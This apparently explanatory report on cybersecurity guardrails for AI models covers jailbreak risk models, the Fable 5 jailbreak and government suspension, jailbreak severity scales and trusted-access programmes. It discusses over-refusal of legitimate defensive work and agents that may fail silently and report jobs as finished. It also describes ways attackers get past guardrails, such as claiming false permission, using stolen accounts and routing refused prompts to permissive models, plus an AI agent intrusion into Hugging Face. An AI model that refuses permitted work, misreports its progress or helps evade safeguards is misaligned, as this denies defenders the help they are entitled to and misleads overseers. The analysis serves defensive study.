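Q is the number of dangerous requests a novice would make per day with no guardrails in the way, so r requests take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those r requests past the guardrails. The novice ends up with the same chance of success, but later. Risk then depends on how many people will keep going that long:

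risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

An invented example shows how delay reduces the risk. Ten novices a year begin an attempt that takes 300 requests, at five a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 10% chance. Four of the ten are willing to spend 60 days, so an unguarded assistant leads to an expected 0.4 successes a year. If guardrails block nobody but add 30 days, and only one person will spend 90, the figure falls to 0.1. If 0.05 successes a year would have happened with no assistant, guardrails cut the assistant's uplift from 0.35 to 0.05.

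The developer in the safety case keeps testing after release. It pays outsiders for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold T, the developer must fix the guardrails or restrict access within one month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the guardrails useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

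The weakest assumption is that the developer will notice the jailbreak in time. The three months in the simulation start when the jailbreak appears, and the month for repairs starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer has about two months to notice it. That is easy if someone posts or sells the jailbreak, but if the person who finds it tells nobody, the only evidence is in the logs, and some customers' logs may not be available for review. The month-long hacktivist campaign would have fit within the two months, but threat reports include only campaigns that someone noticed.

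Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values. They say the argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or where the harm follows within days. The argument covers only novices, so it would not apply to GTG-1002 or any other well-funded group. It also assumes stricter identity checks than the ones people evaded in Anthropic's reports. The developer in the example might use login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, whereas one Iranian operator in the September report used free Claude accounts spread over 16 organisations.

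### Moving to another model

The safety case compares a world with the guarded assistant to one where it has not been deployed. In its model, novices keep using that assistant even when the guardrails slow them down, but a real attacker can switch to another model. If the comparison includes other companies' models, each capable new model with weak guardrails reduces the measured uplift of the guarded one. The developer could then more easily show that its own product adds little risk, even though the total risk to the public had risen.

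AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the leading open-weight models perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also ran models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

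Open-weight models that trail the best closed models by only months can still be much less capable if the closed models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and it warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The model beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Strong guardrails on those American models could therefore still deny attackers abilities they can't get from a model they download.

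Guardrails on open-weight models offer much less protection, because the developer can't supervise their use and users can often undo the refusal training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied after the testers asked a few more times. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without refusing. The developer also can't withdraw a released model if someone later finds a dangerous use for it.

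Some users already use more than one model. The operator of the virus research platform added software that sent prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to plan attacks on air defences ran a private model alongside it. The Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs moved to an uncensored model after a refusal.

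A guardrail can still limit users who switch to a weaker model, depending on how capable that model is. One researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic, which was assessing its own safeguards, judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, well short of what a better model could have offered.

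### Why criminals still use closed models

Criminals still use closed models despite refusals and bans, which suggests they don't see free open-weight models as an equally good substitute. Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models, and that some appeared to do so through compromised company accounts. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access, with brokers, resellers and fake discount sites that steal the login details of anyone who signs up. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

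This evidence is biased towards closed models. The Talos logs come from a few commercial AI tools, and Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service. Criminals who run a model on their own machines don't appear in any provider's records. Criminals' preference for closed models may also depend on guardrails being weak. If a false claim of permission is usually enough to get past the guardrails, they have no reason to settle for a less capable model. Stricter guardrails could push more of them towards open-weight models, but nobody has measured how many would switch.

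Price may also draw attackers away from closed models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone using a stolen account pays nothing, which may be one reason stolen access to closed models is still attractive.

### When delay is worth having

Delaying attackers is most useful when defenders can use the extra time. Suppose a new closed model can find a serious flaw in common software, and guardrails stop attackers from using this ability until an open-weight model catches up five months later. A company that installs the repair within a month is safe before most attackers can find the flaw. A company that takes eight months to update its systems is exposed for the last three. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders.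 Trusted access also helps, because defenders can use the stronger model while attackers can't.

In this example, a guardrail on the closed model can delay attackers by at most five months. A universal jailbreak that takes six hours to find could leave defenders with almost none of that time. Whether they get weeks or months then depends on how quickly the provider notices and blocks the jailbreak.

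Delay also helps against rare catastrophes, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose unrestricted help from a model would add a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. Keeping that help out of reach for six months prevents 500 expected deaths. Few people attempt such attacks, and each attempt takes a long time, so extra effort may persuade some to give up. But AISI's estimate of the gap covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how long a biology guardrail would delay attackers.

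Delay does little against cheap attacks that criminals can repeat on thousands of targets, such as phishing or trying stolen passwords. The attacker can use a weaker model and make up for its lower success rate with more attempts. At AISI's prices, one run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheaper model succeeded only a tenth as often, it would still produce about seven times as many successes for the same money. More attempts don't help with a step the weaker model can't do at all, so guardrails remain more useful against difficult attacks on well-defended networks.

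### What a possible target should assume

A hospital or water company should assume that its attackers have a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models of half a year ago, with no working guardrails or monitoring. If the measured gap held, an open-weight model would match the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by January 2027, although the most recent advances may take longer to copy. When a published result shows a closed model doing something new in cybersecurity, defenders can therefore roughly estimate when attackers may be able to do the same.

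Some attackers will use a jailbreak or a stolen account to get better models than that. Targets should not expect the provider to cut them off in time. Anthropic reports break-ins that took two to three hours, while stolen keys stayed in use for weeks. Notifying victims afterward, as happened with GTG-1002, helps them repair the damage but can't replace their own monitoring.

Older detection methods may also work less well. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Nick Biasini of Talos recommends that companies log how AI agents move through their networks and set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch. A honeypot works the same way whichever model the intruder uses.

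## What happened when a government treated a jailbreak as a security breach?

A provider that relies on delay and detection expects people to get past its guardrails sometimes, and plans to fix each gap while the model stays on sale. The US government did not let Anthropic do this with Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, three days after the model's release, the government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak, and customers everywhere lost access for nearly three weeks.

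### From release to restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

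Testers had already attacked the guardrails for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. CNAS cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model, but does not specify how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak worked on.

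The report that alarmed the government came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took the report to administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards. Amazon would not discuss the details.

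Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that officials did not describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The Commerce Department's order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's bulletin *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls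 against a particular frontier model.

### The government's reasons

The order gave no specifics, so outsiders know the government's reasons mainly from what officials told reporters, often anonymously. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials made the most serious claim, that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, anyone with an ordinary account could have used abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. An official also told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

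Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had responded. One accused it of "recklessness", and another source said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. According to a Politico report relayed by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a senior White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said the first call contained no details.

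The government may have had a more urgent reason to act. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would explain the hurry, but the explanation is tentative because Semafor's sources were unnamed and it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion.

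Other officials were worried about AI-assisted hacking at the time. Ten days after the order, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had recently cut the time federal officials have to deal with serious flaws to three days. There was also a plausible argument for using export controls. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a lawyer's commentary, Loveless sets out the case that these controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

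The public evidence doesn't support the claim about full cyber abilities, which would have justified almost any urgency. The complaint about Anthropic's attitude is more plausible. Officials had a few hours to judge a technical report, and the company assuring them that the problem was minor had a commercial interest in the product. But a 90-minute deadline with no explanation gave Anthropic little chance to show that it was taking the problem seriously.

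### Anthropic's answer and the outside experts

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic argued that the bypass had produced almost nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. It described a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody in the industry could release a new one.

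By June 30, Anthropic had tested that defence. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. The company concluded that the technique had given access to no ability unique to Mythos, only to routine defensive work that Fable 5's safety margin would normally block.

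These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little extra help. They are much weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a method that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and Anthropic gives no details of how it ran the comparison. Calling the whole finding routine is also a little generous, because the demonstration, however simple, was exploit development, which is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk requests that Fable 5 should block.

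Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The company asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws, to review Amazon's report. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she found the bypass easy to carry out but considered the model's answers exactly what defenders need. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the research. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised an open letter calling for an end to the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving.

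The letter is convincing about what Amazon's researchers obtained but less so about the model behind the guardrails. As Kahn notes, the officials said they were worried about Mythos, the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attack ranges, a much harder test than finding flaws in a piece of code.

Politics makes both sides harder to judge. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and questioned whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that the choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", may have worsened the dispute.

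### The fix and its price

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker.

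The 99% figure applies to a single technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would work against variations on it, which a determined attacker would try next. Anthropic says the government testers who praised its guardrails had examined both the old and new versions. If so, the old ones were already strong when the Commerce Department issued its order.

Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false positives that the new classifier causes in routine coding. Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the technique, but the extra false positives suggest that she was right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic lifted part of the restriction two months later with Fable 5.1, which allows everyone to search source code for flaws. That covers much of what Amazon's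 researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Anthropic also had to give the government a larger role, promising officials early access to powerful new models and their guardrails, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No statute required his approval for a release, and someone familiar with the episode had already described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce. Anthropic wants rules of this kind written into law and applied to every frontier developer.

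Researchers also benefited from the dispute. Anthropic opened a programme that lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, attribute this openness to pressure from the suspension, since the company's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks still requires confidentiality. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

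### How Anthropic would score a jailbreak

Nobody in June had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Early in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
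- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The assessor adds the four scores:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability

The total places the jailbreak in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor can raise the calculated band if the score seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other factors.

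*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A prompt that anyone can copy and that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a database attack that any beginner's tutorial covers is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the score of the same output can change over time. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component in a huge number of Java programs, and it let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, capability gain would be high. Breadth would be zero if the technique worked on that flaw alone, which would lower the total. But Anthropic may raise a band, among other reasons, when a jailbreak finds a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw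 in widely used software, so the assessor could still rate the jailbreak as severe.

Suppose a model finds Log4Shell today after the same jailbreak. Its answer is the same as before, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

In the June case, Amazon's bypass was easy, so it would score high for weaponisation and perhaps discoverability. On Anthropic's evidence, however, other models could do everything in the report, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. If officials were right that it unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, capability gain and breadth would both be near the maximum and it would probably be critical. The rating therefore depends on what else the technique could unlock, which an assessor would still have to find out.

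With a moving baseline, a competitor's weakly guarded release lowers the score without making the public any safer. A safety case that counts other companies' models has the same drawback. The lower score is still the right one for a provider to use when deciding which bypass to fix first.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale, which also covers only cyber jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, had helped write it. CNAS had proposed a third set of axes in June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

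| What the assessor asks | Anthropic, July | Frontier Model Forum, November | CNAS, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
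| Does it last through long tasks? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

The Forum kept the moving baseline. It grades every axis from zero to three and groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood. Capability gain has more influence than in Anthropic's draft, because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the final rating. So a jailbreak that gives attackers little can't get a high rating just because it is public and easy to use. The Forum also warns that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and says the provider should handle it under its usual policies.

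On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in an attack as it would be with no guardrails. Officials believed something close to this had happened in June, so the scale would at least have shown them what to test. But the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 while it collects comments, which Business Standard reports it will do until December 21.

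### The comparison with CVSS

Software companies have rated flaws for nearly two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. Anthropic cites CVSS as a model for a shared scale for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security practitioners, welcomes the idea but warns that CVSS has often misled its users. Its author helped found a rival scoring project for AI flaws at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and suggests that the project host the new scale.

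CVSS scores measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether criminals are using it, whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet or what the owner keeps there. The article cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has now replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a method that includes these factors.

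Anthropic's jailbreak scale avoids part of this problem because its ratings depend partly on what attackers can already do. A CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still has the 10 it received in 2021. Active use by attackers also affects how fast Anthropic promises to respond, though it isn't one of the scale's four axes.

The criticism about context is harder to answer. The scale gives a jailbreak the same score whether it is used on a customer service chatbot or on an agent with access to a company's live systems, though the consequences could be very different. CNAS's depth axis would help a little, since it measures whether a jailbreak works when a model acts on its own over a long task. But only the organisation that runs an agent knows what that agent can reach, and Resilient Cyber's article predicts that most organisations will skip assessing this, as they did with CVSS.

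Critics also object to providers scoring their own failures. Admitting to a critical jailbreak damages a provider's reputation and perhaps its position in court, so providers have a reason to choose low scores. The Forum's version shares the scoring among several companies, but those companies' own models are being scored too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a common scale but propose that an independent clearing house do the grading, while CNAS would have US government bodies reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. Either arrangement would have been useful on June 12, when Anthropic and officials were making claims about a report that almost nobody else had seen.

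### A boundary or one layer of several

The government responded to the jailbreak as a software maker would to a broken security boundary, which the maker must repair even if the intruder has taken little. Anthropic treated Fable 5's guardrails as layers in a defence in depth and had never offered them as a security boundary. It therefore saw a narrow bypass as a routine fault that it could repair while people kept using the model.

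Anthropic's description fits AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested by December 2025. A rule requiring withdrawal after any bypass would have removed all of them from sale. But Anthropic also told the public that guardrails kept Fable 5 from offering any of Mythos 5's unique offensive abilities. If only guardrails keep those abilities from millions of users, officials had good reason to ask how much further a bypass could go. In its first answer, Anthropic mainly discussed how little this one had produced.

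The government lifted its controls on terms much closer to Anthropic's view than to the position it had taken in June. It accepted more testing, faster reporting, and a classifier that stops one technique more than 99% of the time, which falls short of a security boundary. The closest thing to a boundary in the settlement was a list of organisations that officials had approved to use Mythos 5. Because only those organisations could use it, officials allowed Mythos 5 back four days before Fable 5, even though it has fewer guardrails.

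## What do guardrails cost the people defending against attacks?

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. A malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, and over a weekend the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent that carried out many thousands of actions. The security team had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had touched.

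The team wanted AI models to do the reading, and first tried leading models over the internet. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the guardrails did not distinguish analyzing an exploit from launching one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left Hugging Face's systems.

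Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the blocks. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a team under attack needs tools that won't refuse malicious code or flag its account (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in making this argument. In its more measured disclosure, the company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

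The intrusion also doesn't show that guardrails fail against attackers. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation, with their cyber refusals reduced, so nobody had to jailbreak them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity, but this is OpenAI's opinion of its own product, and the incident did not test it.

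### Why a guardrail blocks the defender

Someone using a model to investigate a break-in has to show it the attack. A classifier that looks for exploit code will find plenty in a compromised server's logs, probably more than in most criminals' requests. Under Anthropic's published categories, analysing server logs after an incident is benign, so any block is probably a false positive. But Hugging Face's logs contained working malicious code, and decoding that code looks a lot like the exploit development that Fable blocks for the general public. People also struggled with this evidence. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

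Even an accurate classifier will block many more defenders than attackers, because there are so many more defenders. Suppose a provider receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
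| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The chance that a blocked request is malicious is

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

More than nine in ten blocks are mistakes. For half of all blocks to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1% without missing more attacks. A deliberate safety margin raises the false positive rate.

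These numbers don't prove that the classifier is too strict. If each wrong block delays someone by ten minutes, the total is 1,665 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters for every malicious request stopped. That delay is worthwhile if the request would have led to a ransomware attack on a hospital, but not if the attacker moves to an open-weight model.

Delays caused by guardrails also harm some users more than others. Losing ten minutes matters little to a developer on an ordinary afternoon, but an incident responder may lose them while an intruder is still inside the network. Long jobs are affected most, because each extra request is another chance of a wrong block, just as each extra attempt gives an attacker another chance to get through. If a team splits its logs into 200 batches and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance that at least one is blocked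 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

### How often models refuse defensive work

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of this burden in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, and all of these refusals were false positives because every request had a legitimate purpose.

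| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

AI models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But a statistical model that used only the presence of such terms and claims of permission predicted refusals little better than chance, while one that used the overall meaning of the request predicted them well. The AI models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, including those defenders make.

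Campbell and colleagues worry most about AI agents that defend systems without supervision. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail silently and report the job as finished. If the refusals are independent, an agent that had to analyse one piece of malware and then harden one system would get through both steps without a refusal about 37% of the time.

The percentages are rough because Campbell and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases and counted vague advice as a refusal, so some of the 12.2% got partial help. The three models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. Current rates could be higher, because Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their layered defences in 2025, or lower, because newer models may read context better.

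Models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. The gap could arise simply because people mention authorisation mainly when a request is sensitive. Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote refused requests without the claim of authorisation, and report that the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model can answer the same request differently when asked twice.

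This looks like the opposite of the Talos logs, where criminals often got help by claiming to own the system they were attacking. But the students sent single messages to 2024 models, while the criminals could argue with newer coding tools over long conversations. Criminals who gave up early also probably left few logs. The model couldn't check the claim in either case, so an honest defender who mentions permission may get less help than a liar who keeps arguing.

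Talos makes the defenders' complaint in Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, published in August 2026. The penalty is the friction that arises when guardrails built for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. Each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the job by hand. Talos advises security teams to measure their own refusal rate, and then to consider other arrangements:

- A team can run a model on its own hardware, which removes the provider's refusals, but buying the processors can take months and few teams have the staff to run them.
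- It can rent space for a model of its choice from a hosting company, though dedicated capacity is often scarce and shared capacity may bring the guardrails back.
- It can keep the hosted model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls, which means maintaining two systems.
- Companies in one industry could pay for a shared model, but they would have to agree on rules and would all need it at once in a crisis.

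Talos doesn't quantify how much guardrails hold defenders back. Its argument also relies on open-weight models having closed most of the gap in reasoning, which is truer of some tasks than others. GLM-5.2 could rebuild a timeline from logs, but in AISI's tests the leading open-weight models were months behind closed ones in cyber ability. The harm from a refusal depends on how much worse a team's alternative is than the hosted model, so it is smallest for routine analysis and largest for finding difficult flaws. Mari DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS course on running models locally, recommends using both hosted and local models (DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*).

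### When a refusal points to a flaw

A refusal can also help the defender. In *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026), CrowdStrike, which sells security products, described a technique it calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery, in which defenders treat a model's refusals as possible signs of problems they can act on. If a model helps with most of a program but refuses to help with one part, that part may deserve a closer look.

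A refusal is a useful clue to a flaw only if the model refuses flawed files more often than sound ones, and the higher the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the clue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and the model refuses to discuss 40% of the flawed files and 10% of the sound ones. It refuses 20 flawed files and 95 sound ones, so a refused file has a 17% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% for all files. An engineer who checks the 115 refused files first will find 20 of the 50 flaws after reading about a ninth of the total.

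A refusal meant to withhold a vulnerability may also show attackers who have the code where to look, although they still have to find and exploit the flaw without the model's help. A provider could hide the refusal by giving a worse answer instead, but Anthropic has already had to apologise for making some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible.

### Who gets looser guardrails

Providers' main remedy for false positives is trusted access, and the base-rate example shows why it could work. If only ten in a million requests from approved users were malicious, the same classifier would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly block about 10,000 legitimate requests. Only about one block in a thousand would be correct. A much looser guardrail makes sense for that group, provided the checks keep criminals out.

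OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, offers two levels of access. Anthropic has offered three since October 6, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. As of early December 2026, these levels worked as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
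| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs | None published |
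| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, specialised cyber models | None published |

The lowest tiers differ in which models they cover. Anthropic's includes its Mythos models from 5.1 onwards, so an independent researcher with a paid account can now apply to use a model once reserved for a few partners. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardened network every time, keeps its standard safeguards unless an organisation has Red approval.

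Approval doesn't remove every refusal. Anthropic still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that its safeguards may also block some work that a tier allows. OpenAI keeps some safeguards even for Red users. Models can also refuse because of their training, even without classifiers. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes resisted legitimate security research, even though Anthropic had supplied it without the extra safeguards on its public models.

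### Stolen and false identities

An approved account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because it has fewer blocks, so both companies require stronger account security. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at login, and customers must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, the login must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to a week at most, unless they also stole the replacement key.

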